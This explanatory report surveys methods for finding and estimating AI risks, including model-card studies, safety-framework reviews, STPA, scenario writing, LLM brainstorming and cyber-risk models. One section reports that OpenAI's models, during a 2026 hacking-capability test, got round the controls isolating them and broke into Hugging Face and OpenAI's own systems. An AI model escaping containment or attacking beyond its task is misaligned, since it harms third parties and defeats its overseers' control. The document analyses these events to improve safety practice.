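Most developers are much smaller than these three companies and have no safety framework. They may instead describe a model's risks in its model card, a short document published with the model. *AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined about 460,000 model cards from the platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116, about 14%, had a section on risks. The researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from these sections.

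That is roughly one distinct risk for every 22 risk sections, which suggests a lot of repetition. Many people who publish a model have adapted someone else's and can easily copy its warnings, so a warning that appears on many model cards may reflect one person's thinking.

The study compared the developers' list with 967 risks that researchers had described, collected in a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and with 869 real events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news reports. Developers wrote mostly about technical faults and bias, while researchers gave more attention to effects on society. Both groups wrote little about fraud and manipulation, although these are common among the recorded incidents.

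Developers and researchers differ partly because they can observe different things. Someone who has trained a model to summarise text can see that it invents facts or handles some dialects badly, and can warn users about it, but cannot observe the model's effect on employment. Researchers can study employment, but they can also list a risk in a paper without showing that it is likely. A longer list of social effects therefore reflects wider attention, but is little evidence of which effects will occur.

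Developers and researchers may both overlook fraud for a similar reason. It requires a person with bad intentions, so developers may not consider it a fault in the model. It is also a familiar crime, so it may interest researchers less if they are looking for something new about AI.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the argument

If fraud appears often in the incident database and rarely in model cards, developers are probably neglecting it. But a risk can be absent from the database and still deserve attention, so its absence is not grounds for criticizing a group that examines it.

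An event enters the database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and reports it. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to defraud 1,000 people, and journalists report 50 of the cases. Suppose another 1,000 people are misdiagnosed because their doctors have lost skill by relying on AI. These errors look like ordinary medical mistakes, so nobody reports them as AI incidents. The database would show 50 cases of fraud and no cases of lost skill, although the number of victims was the same.

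Gradual harms often involve no single event that a journalist could report. For example, public trust might fall by one percentage point a year for twenty years. Counting entries also ignores the scale of each harm, since one entry may describe an embarrassing chatbot reply and another a fault that affected millions of people.

The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence of low risk when the record is short. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 53%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of four years passing without one. Four years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a yearly chance that high at the usual 95% confidence level. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the reasons for doubting it must come from other evidence.

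For these reasons, the database can't show whether developers are right to concentrate on faults or researchers on society. But the finding that both groups neglect fraud is more convincing than any conclusion about slow harms, because fraud produces visible events with identifiable victims.

### Who evaluates the effects on society?

A document can mention a risk that nobody tests for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined how models are tested on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. The study analysed 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release, and it included interviews with model developers.

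Developers reported little on these subjects, often superficially, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Universities, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

Outsiders can examine only some of these risks. Anyone with access to a model can compare its answers about men and women, but only the developer knows how much energy the training took, where the data came from and what it paid the workers who labelled disturbing images. In the interviews, developers said that such disclosures often had low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. Energy use is a clear case of cumulative risk, but nobody can calculate the total if companies don't publish their figures.

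The study probably understates the gap for slow harms. Among social effects, bias and privacy have the best-established tests. Measuring loss of skills or trust would require studying people over several years, and a report released with a new model cannot include such a study.

Governments also neglect some risks. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used language models to classify more than 900 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they mention. Security weaknesses and lack of transparency came up much more often than dangers from many AI systems interacting. This kind of classification is useful for finding neglected risks, but mentions are a poor measure of protection. A strategy paper that names twenty risks in one paragraph would count as covering more than a binding law that deals with one risk thoroughly.

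### How outside reviewers rate the search for risks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and assigning responsibility. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%, so a few careless companies alone cannot explain the low scores.

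One of the most common weaknesses was the lack of a systematic search for unknown risks. The reviewers scored frameworks from 2025, so the scores don't directly assess Anthropic's and Google's current versions. The scores also depend on how the reviewers weighted each criterion and on what companies put in writing, so a company that does good work privately could score badly. Still, the criticism applies to much of the current text. Google names the sources it uses to find risks and Anthropic promises to explain its choices, but neither framework gives staff a way to judge whether an important danger is missing from the list.

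### When the tests themselves caused harm

In 2026, several developers' own security tests reached real outside systems. The break-in at Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

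Developers' frameworks had described some elements of the risk that testing a model could harm outsiders. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills might bypass a sandbox, the closed environment in which staff run it. OpenAI's stated concern was that it would then lose its ability to track and reduce other risks. Its tracked and research categories did not include testing as a source of harm to outsiders.

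The framework's advice on testing increases this hazard. It tells staff to use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests and to give it the best available tools. This is sensible for measurement, because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses the task. But it also means giving a highly capable model with weak safeguards a task that involves breaking into computers, with only the isolation of the test environment to protect everyone else.

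The other two frameworks have a similar gap. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. It separately assesses high-risk internal uses of models that might undermine human control, which could cover part of the gap. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems focuses on sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model that goes beyond the bounds of an exercise and attacks a third party's server doesn't fit that description well.

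The break-in at Hugging Face was also far too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since nothing suggests that it came near thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the fault that caused it, a test environment not secure enough to contain the model, could do much greater damage with a more capable model. A high threshold for severity helps a company concentrate on the worst outcomes, but staff can miss the small accidents that lead up to them.

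Afterwards, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It had mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. It also paused part of its training for two weeks.

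In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it was still promising the update. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed research as a stage with its own safeguards, starting with containing models in sandboxes.

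## Which methods can identify a risk before there are incidents to learn from?

Reviewers who scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks in 2025 often found no systematic search for unknown risks. Dozens of methods for such a search exist, and many are older than today's AI. Six common methods suit different purposes.

| Method | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out | Best suited to find |
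|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | A few analysts, sometimes with outside experts | Research papers, patents, news, online forums | A short list of developments to watch | New technologies and uses that an organisation has overlooked |
| Delphi | A panel of experts who answer separately | Questionnaires and summaries of earlier answers | A ranked list, with the level of agreement | Risks that scattered specialists already suspect |
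| Taxonomy checklist | Project staff | A published list of risks and a description of the system | The listed risks that apply | Known harms that staff forgot |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Engineers and the people who run the system | A diagram of who controls what | Chains of events that lead to harm, and ways to break them | Unsafe interactions between parts that all work |
| Scenario writing | People who would live with the system | A short briefing and a date in the future | Stories, sorted into themes | Effects on daily life over several years |
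| Brainstorming by language models | Copies of a model in different roles, and people who check the results | A description of the system | A long list of possible consequences | Indirect effects for people to examine |

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change. Analysts choose a subject and a period, then read widely, including outside their own field. They record each sign, such as a laboratory result or an odd complaint on a forum. They discard anything trivial or already well known, group the rest and discuss what each group could lead to.

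Foresight teams now use AI for some of the reading that a scan requires. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, draws on the views of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The benefit these experts named most often was saving time, at 39%, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025). A few teams have AI agents that collect and group information continuously. But somebody still has to decide which of the many signs matter, and a scan can easily fail at this step. It can also miss whatever nobody writes about, such as a company's secret research or a change too gradual to be news.

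Researchers rarely go back to check their horizon scans, but ecologists have done so for one of theirs. In 2009, William Sutherland and colleagues chose 15 little-known topics that could affect wildlife, and they reviewed the list ten years later. Some topics, including microplastic pollution, had become much more important, while others had developed little.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine experts' judgements without a meeting, where the most senior or confident person might dominate. A coordinator asks each expert the same question, for instance which risks from AI in schools could become serious within ten years. The experts answer separately and anonymously. The coordinator merges duplicate answers and sends the list back, and the experts rate each risk and give reasons. In the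 next round, they see the group's ratings and the reasons of those who disagreed, and can change their answers. Most panels stop after two to four rounds.

Panel members may also agree because they are tired or drift towards the majority view. If only one expert out of twenty understands an unusual risk, the other nineteen may rate it so low that it disappears from the final ranking. A careful coordinator therefore keeps a separate list of risks that received low ratings but had strong arguments for taking them seriously.

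In a 1999 review of experiments on Delphi, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that it produced more accurate judgements than ordinary group discussion in five studies, produced less accurate ones in one, and tied in two. Many of the experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. These results are fairly good evidence that Delphi improves people's estimates, but weak evidence that it helps them think of a risk nobody has mentioned.

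### A hypothetical AI tutor for every pupil

Checklists, STPA and scenario writing are easier to compare on a single case. In this hypothetical example, a school system plans to give each of its 60,000 pupils an AI tutor for mathematics and writing. The tutor will set exercises, offer hints, comment on drafts and send teachers a weekly summary. No pupil has used it yet, so there are no incidents to study.

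The staff start with a taxonomy, such as the 13 categories of Uuk and colleagues or the larger collection at MIT. For each entry, they ask whether it could happen here, to whom, and through which feature of the tutor. Under privacy, they realise that pupils will tell the tutor about illnesses and family quarrels. The supplier stores these conversations, so they could leak. Under discrimination, they note that the tutor might give harsher feedback to pupils who write in a dialect or are still learning the language.

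The staff can test both findings. They can submit 200 pairs of essays that make the same points, with dialect in only one essay of each pair, and compare the tutor's comments. They can also try to make the tutor reveal another pupil's conversation.

A checklist is quick to use and needs little training, but its usefulness depends on its entries. Uuk and colleagues' map has no entry for loss of skills, and its entry on overreliance is so broad that staff could tick it without describing what would go wrong in a classroom.

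### Linking known faults to the people they could hurt

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tested a more elaborate way to use a list. They chose five kinds of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. With help from GPT-4, they wrote short scenarios showing each bias in medical diagnosis or hiring, with questions about its effects on four parties, including patients and developers. They recruited 251 students from two European universities, most of them in technical subjects. After an hour's lecture, each student read two scenarios and picked up to two harms per scenario from a list. The team also had ChatGPT answer the same questions and pooled its answers with the students'.

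The most common choice for patients was damage to health and well-being, whatever the bias, while for job applicants it was usually a lost opportunity. The team also looked for links between particular biases and particular harms. The answers clearly differed from one bias to another in only one of the eight combinations of field and party, though four more passed a looser test. In those five combinations, the team found 23 links that were more common than expected, but with about 200 possible links, chance alone could produce around ten at the significance level the team used.

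ECHO can help staff think about whom a known bias would hurt. In the tutor case, it might prompt them to consider how biased feedback affects parents and teachers as well as pupils. But Tantalaki and colleagues left out harms to society as a whole, because these are hard to trace to one design decision, so this version could not find systemic risks. They also did not compare ECHO with another method. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios without violence, which suggests that they did not always understand the list.

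### How STPA traces a lost signal

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems such as aircraft and spacecraft. Many older safety methods focus on parts that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, such as those that happen because the person in charge misunderstands the situation.

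In the tutor case, the analysts first name the loss they want to prevent: pupils leaving school without skills they need. They then describe a dangerous state that could lead to it, in which a pupil falls behind for weeks and no adult knows.

Next, they draw a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Without the tutor, a teacher sets the work and sees the wrong answers, half-finished pages and puzzled faces. Once the tutor is in use, most of these signs go to the software, and the teacher receives the weekly summary.

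The third step is to ask how each decision in the diagram could be unsafe. STPA has four standard prompts, which the analysts apply here to the teacher's decision to give extra help:

- **Missing:** a pupil needs help and gets none.
- **Harmful:** the teacher takes a pupil out of a lesson for help with something the pupil already understands.
- **Badly timed:** help comes only after the end-of-year exam.
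- **Wrong duration:** the teacher stops helping after two good weeks, which is too soon.

Finally, the analysts ask why a sensible teacher would do any of these things. Suppose the summary shows how many exercises each pupil has finished. Two pupils finish all 20, but one needs three hints and the other needs 70, so the tutor has practically done the second pupil's work. The teacher sees "20 out of 20" for both, and no longer sees the mistakes pupils make along the way because the tutor now handles them. The hints work as designed, the figures are correct and the teacher reads every summary, yet the second pupil gets no help from the teacher.

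The analysts can trace the chain to higher levels of the diagram. Officials see that pupils are finishing more exercises, conclude that fewer are struggling, and cut support staff. A teacher who does become suspicious then has nobody to send the pupil to.

Based on this analysis, the summary should show first attempts and the number of hints, pupils should do a short exercise without the tutor every week, and a named person should have to respond when a pupil's results fall. Staff who had only ticked "overreliance" would have had no particular reason to redesign the summary.

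STPA can take weeks and produce hundreds of chains without showing which are likely. Analysts also can't find problems in anything they leave out of the diagram, such as the supplier's software updates. The method is harder to apply to the erosion of public trust, where nobody is clearly in control. For groups of AI agents, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* offers a related technique called Agentology, which uses one kind of diagram for the agents and another for the steps of a process. Its examples, which include smart electricity grids and social welfare, are constructed scenarios, so they show how harm could arise but not how often.

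### Trials of STPA

Researchers have tried STPA on AI systems, though mostly in demonstrations. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied STPA and an older method that looks for ways each part or step could fail to the development of an image generator. They found technical, social and ethical hazards, many of which came from interactions between models, users and development teams. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent that might act against its developer, and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis could miss. Neither study compared independent teams analyzing the same system with and without STPA, so the results may depend heavily on the analysts' skill.

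Leveson and John Thomas describe a stronger test in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Specialists in several methods analysed the same nuclear plant design without knowing that a real accident had already occurred with it. Only those using STPA identified how the accident could happen. This is one case, reported by people who promote the method, but the findings were checked against a real event.

### Stories from five years ahead

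STPA is good at tracing how a system works day to day, but less helpful for imagining how years of use will change people. To explore those changes, the school system could ask 90 pupils, parents, teachers and software engineers to write a short story set five years after the launch. Each story would have a setting, characters with aims, and events that lead to some effect of the tutor. Two researchers would label the effects separately, compare their labels and sort the effects into themes.

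One pupil might write about a 16-year-old who has used the tutor since she was 11. Her homework is excellent, but in an exam she can't start an essay because nothing suggests a first sentence. A teacher might describe a younger colleague who has never had to explain fractions to a class until the tutor fails for a week. The first story is about dependence and the second is about a profession losing a skill, which becomes a systemic risk if every school relies on the same product.

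*Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024) describes the aim of scenario writing as choosing between more and less desirable futures rather than repairing a known fault. The schools might decide before the launch that pupils will write one essay a month alone and that new teachers will train without the tutor. Both measures are cheap and easy to reverse, so the schools would not need proof that the stories will come true.

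### Do different people foresee different harms?

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used scenario writing to explore how generative AI in the news could cause harm. They recruited 156 people in the European Union, divided equally among news consumers, content creators such as journalists, and technology workers. Each person wrote a story of about 300 words about harm five years in the future, with a main character from their own group. The team removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed signs of AI use or too little effort, leaving 119.

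Nearly all the stories involved worse journalism, and all three groups often wrote about lost jobs and false news. But harm to well-being, such as depression after online harassment, appeared mainly in the consumers' stories. Consumers also wrote the most about no longer knowing what to trust. The few stories about hacking came mainly from technology workers. A panel of only technology workers would probably have paid little attention to mental health.

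The study's design may have exaggerated some of these results. People asked to write about a journalist will naturally think of journalists' problems. The briefing listed inaccuracy and bias as weaknesses of generative AI, which could help explain why so many stories included them. Each group had only 35 to 43 usable stories, mostly from white and well-educated people. The study is evidence that different groups notice different harms, but Kieslich and colleagues had no risk experts do the same task, so it can't show that affected people find more than experts would.

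Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked 106 people in the United States for stories about personal chatbots. This time the stories could describe good or bad effects, and the writers explained why those effects mattered. The effects they imagined varied with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI. So in the tutor case, a school system that recruited writers at parents' evenings would probably miss the concerns of parents who never attend.

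In 2026, the same three researchers proposed adding the method to official risk assessments and provided a practical guide (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*). *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that AI companies also write scenarios, some for the next few months, some for several years ahead and some for emergencies. It warns that scenario analysis gives little guidance on which causes of change to combine, so the results depend heavily on what the participants know.

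### When language models brainstorm

In minutes, a language model can suggest consequences that a workshop might need a day to collect. Researchers often combine models with the Futures Wheel, in which people write an event in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next. They then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds.

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tried this on four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a program that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted dying. They used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and gave each a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. Each set of six produced an average of 27 to 47 distinct risks, depending on the product. For comparison, 42 experts and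 42 laypeople worked through the wheel individually, some with AI help.

A panel of 170 experts judged 93% of the risks the models described to be systemic, and seven senior specialists judged about 75% to be. For most of the human groups, raters considered fewer than half of the risks systemic, although they thought these risks more likely and more severe. The instructions partly explain the difference in the systemic share. In the last round, the models were prompted to describe a systemic consequence and given an explanation of what that meant, so they wrote about "global" markets and "widespread" unrest almost by default.

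The list for the toy includes the risk that "child developmental monitoring becomes ineffective at scale". This is close to the danger traced using STPA in the tutor case, but a teacher could not tell from the list how the problem would happen or what to change. The specialists rejected other entries because those risks applied to any AI product or because the product could hardly cause them.

The specialists also added 19 risks. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse, and whether the school or the police would find out. The hypothetical schools need to answer the same question about the tutor before any pupil uses it.

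In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had the models exchange ideas. Their system starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and asks the model who else a product affects, which adds roles such as parents and pharmacists. It then connects the roles in a network. Each simulated person reads the risks suggested by certain others and proposes more. The system can favour ideas from those who connect otherwise separate groups, as a parent connects home and school.

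The researchers tested the results with 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, who worked in 11 teams. Six teams began with risks from the simulated network, and five began with the same number of risks from human AI practitioners. All the teams then used the Futures Wheel to think about companion chatbots.

| Average number of risks per team | Began with the network's risks | Began with practitioners' risks |
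|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second round | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third round | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The extra risks all came from the later rounds, which is encouraging for a method meant to find indirect effects. But the study used only 11 teams and one product. If one of the six teams had listed 18 more risks than it otherwise would have, the group's average would have risen by three.

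In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues reported that their network's ideas were more novel than those from a single model, by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale. This figure warrants caution because the researchers rated the ideas indirectly. They matched each idea to a list of 244 risks from workshops with 45 practitioners, which experts had already rated, and used those ratings. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks had a match, so the models missed more than half of what the workshops had found. A risk that no practitioner had thought of received no score, even though it might have been the most novel. Researchers had already written about one of the top-scoring ideas, unhealthy reliance on a chatbot.

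Both teams recommend using models to widen the search for risks and people to judge the results. Zhou and colleagues add that nobody should present simulated stakeholders' responses to a regulator as evidence of consulting real ones. Doing so would be tempting because simulated stakeholders cost almost nothing and don't criticize the product publicly.

### Longer lists and better predictions

These studies mostly count risks or ask people to rate them, and neither measures foresight. Suppose the school tutor eventually causes ten harms. One team listed 15 risks in advance and another listed 21, but both lists included the same six of those harms. The second team foresaw no more than the first, and it gave the schools 15 false leads to investigate instead of nine. Likelihood ratings don't solve this problem, because the raters don't know the future either and may share the team's mistaken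 assumptions.

Shared assumptions can also make a search look more complete than it is. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults remain in a program by comparing the lists of two inspectors:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both lists

If one team finds 20 risks, another finds 25, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 (20 × 25 ÷ 10). Together the teams have found 35, so about 15 remain to be found. But the formula works only if the teams search independently and each risk is equally easy to find. If both teams had studied the same taxonomy, 18 risks might be on both lists. The estimate would then fall to about 28, of which they had found 27, and the search would seem almost finished only because both teams had looked in the same places.

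Adding more language models may not help much, since different models often make the same mistakes. Fröhling and colleagues tried three models from two companies. The largest, GPT-5, produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but all three produced almost no environmental consequences. The human specialists, by contrast, mentioned electronic waste from discarded toys. A team that can add only one more participant will probably gain more from a person with a different job or background than from another model.

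Few researchers check whether the risks they identified later occurred. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 studies from the previous decade, but they focused on why researchers used scenarios and who took part, not on whether the risks occurred. Participants in *Anticipating Impacts* wrote stories about the news that were set in 2028, so researchers will soon be able to compare those stories with what has happened by then.

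A quicker check, used in the nuclear comparison, is to describe a system as it was before a known incident and see whether analysts who have not heard of the incident can foresee it. This is harder when the analyst is a language model, because its training data may include reports of the incident. Researchers would need an unpublished incident or one that happened after the model was trained.

Warnings are also difficult to check because a good one can prevent the harm. If the schools redesign the weekly summary and no pupil falls behind unnoticed, the STPA analysts may seem to have worried about nothing. The school system could learn more by introducing the new summary in half its schools, chosen at random, a term before the others. If teachers in the first group noticed struggling pupils sooner than teachers in the second, that would be good evidence that the danger was real and that the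 new summary reduced it.

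## How can the probability and severity of a future risk be estimated?

Analysts using STPA can identify hundreds of ways in which an AI system might cause harm, but a school or a bank can deal with only some of them. To choose, it needs to estimate how likely each chain of events is and how much damage it would do. Staff can count past cases if the harm is common, but if it has never happened, analysts usually divide the chain into steps, estimate each step separately and multiply the results, which they call risk modelling.

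### A long outage at a shared AI provider

Suppose that many banks rely on one AI provider to check payments for fraud. During a long outage they switch to substitutes, such as older software or a second provider. If the substitutes fail as well, payments stop. An analyst estimates a 0.1 chance of a long outage each year, a 0.3 chance that the substitutes then fail, and a loss of €2 billion if they do:

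expected yearly loss = 0.1 × 0.3 × €2 billion = €60 million

The 0.3 is the conditional probability that the substitutes fail when the provider is already down. On an ordinary day they might fail only 2% of the time, but during an outage every bank would turn to them at once. An analyst who used the 2% figure would get €4 million, which is fifteen times too low.

An event tree sets out the same reasoning as branches, starting with one event and splitting wherever things could go well or badly. Here the analyst adds a branch for how quickly the provider recovers and ignores the small losses that occur when the substitutes work.

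| Path through the tree | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long outage | 0.9 | None | None |
| Outage, substitutes work | 0.07 | Ignored | None |
| Outage, substitutes fail, provider back within three days | 0.024 | €1 billion | €24 million |
| Outage, substitutes fail, provider down for longer | 0.006 | €6 billion | €36 million |

The last path is only a quarter as likely as the one above it, yet it accounts for 60% of the expected loss.

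In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with the harm and identifying what would have to go wrong to produce it. Payments stop only if the provider is down and the substitutes fail. A power cut, a software fault or an attack could each bring the provider down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety in the United States.

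### What a rough estimate can still reveal

The figure of €60 million looks more certain than it is. The analyst might put the chance of an outage between 0.02 and 0.3, the chance that the substitutes then fail between 0.1 and 0.6, and the loss between €0.5 billion and €10 billion. Multiplying the three lowest values gives €1 million a year, and multiplying the three highest gives €1.8 billion.

Both extremes require all three estimates to lie at the same end of their ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation shows how unusual that is by drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. If the three estimates are independent and each doubling within a range is equally likely, nine in ten results fall between about €5 million and €350 million. The average is about €92 million, well above the original €60 million, because a few combinations of high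 values raise it.

The analyst can also change one estimate at a time and keep the others at their original values.

| Estimate that changes | Result at its lowest value | Result at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an outage | €12 million | €180 million |
| Chance that substitutes fail | €20 million | €120 million |
| Size of the loss | €15 million | €300 million |

The size of the loss matters most, so the banks would learn more from studying what a payment stoppage costs than from refining the outage figure.

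The banks can also use the model to compare safeguards. With the original estimates, halving the chance that the substitutes fail would save €30 million a year, compared with €15 million for halving the chance that an outage lasts more than three days. If better substitutes cost €20 million a year, they are worth buying whenever the expected loss without them is above €40 million, so the banks can decide without knowing whether the true figure is €100 million or €1 billion.

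### Bayesian networks and shared causes

A chain of single estimates can hide a cause that affects several steps. Suppose attackers cause one in five of the provider's long outages and usually hit the substitutes too, so that the substitutes fail in 90% of those outages and 15% of the others. The overall chance that the substitutes fail during a long outage is still 0.3, but attacks now account for 60% of the cases in which everything fails.

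A Bayesian network represents such connections in a diagram. Each circle stands for something uncertain, such as the cause of the outage, and each arrow shows that one thing changes the probability of another. New information changes the estimates throughout the network. When the banks learn that an outage began with an attack, the chance that their substitutes will fail rises from 30% to 90%. If they know only that everything has failed, they can infer that an attack was probably the cause. The network also shows that a second provider with the same security weakness would give them little protection against the worst cases.

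*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to decide when an AI model makes cyberattacks unacceptably dangerous. It illustrates the idea with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The network combines a model's test results with information about attackers and defences to estimate the probability of serious harm. A regulator could then require an audit or a pause when that probability passes a fixed limit. The probability of serious harm is closer to what the public cares about than a score on a hacking test.

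Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply Bayesian updating to a single AI system in use. Their model continually revises its estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and algorithms. It doesn't cover risks from interactions between AI systems, although they suggest analysts could add these as further components.

Bayesian networks become difficult to fill in as they grow. If ten yes-or-no factors affect one event, the analyst may need a separate probability for each of the 1,024 combinations. Ordinary networks also can't contain loops, which is a serious limitation because many systemic risks involve feedback, as when employers' stricter screening leads people to send more applications. Analysts can work around this by drawing a separate copy of the network for each month or year, but every copy needs more estimates.

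### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries combined such techniques into probabilistic risk assessment, a systematic search for the ways a complex system could fail, with estimates of how likely and severe each failure would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) revises the method for general-purpose AI. Engineers can look up how often a power station's generators and transformers break, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates.

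Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from things the system does badly, such as overlooking a safety rule, and from things it does too well, such as manipulating people.

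Next, assessors write scenarios and divide them into conditional steps. A simple scenario might require that a model has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse leads to harm. Test results provide evidence for particular steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can consider how closely the test resembled real use and then treat that figure as partial evidence of how often criminals would succeed.

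Assessors choose from nine bands of likelihood and six of severity, so they don't have to give exact probabilities. The highest likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members estimate separately and discuss large differences, and the team then records the highest estimate that still seems reasonable.

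This method addresses systemic harm more than most tests of AI models do. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, a diagnostic system is slightly biased against a group of patients. The harm accumulates as more people use the system, spreads as other hospitals adopt similar models, and becomes harder to reverse as doctors adapt their work to the software. The final report can group scenarios under headings such as damage to the economy, government or the social fabric.

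The report summarizes each group of risks by the highest level of any scenario in it. This prevents many minor risks from hiding a severe one, but it also makes ten moderate risks look no worse than one. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level for readers concerned about cumulative risk. The results are deliberately cautious because the report records the highest reasonable estimate.

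There is little evidence yet on how well the method works. The spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests when the paper appeared. Expert reviewers liked how it divides complex scenarios and records assumptions, but asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgement, so that events they rate as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different assessors may not reach exactly the same risk levels.

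### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

The nonprofit SaferAI has gone further and put money values on the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by powerful states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

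Suppose that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes €500,000 in damage. The expected damage is €10 million a year. If AI increases each of these four factors by half, the expected damage rises to about €51 million, because 1.5⁴ is roughly 5. A modest increase in every factor can therefore raise the expected damage more than a large increase in one.

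The team first estimated the damage without AI, using past cases, police and industry data, and expert reviews. It then linked the four factors to two tests of AI models. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. These estimates can be reused as models solve harder tasks.

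Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Each expert still had to make about 50 estimates, in two rounds separated by a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

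With the AI available in late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It was even higher with a future AI able to solve every task in the two tests. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all scenarios, which suggests that AI can help attackers carry out both more attacks and better ones.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more even ones. That lowers the average even if the attacks don't change, just as the wide ranges in the bank example raised it. The lower estimates are therefore poor evidence that AI made anyone safer.

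In the ransomware scenario, the probability estimates of human and simulated experts differed by 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine sets of results could therefore be much too low. The human answers also had problems, as one expert apparently ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

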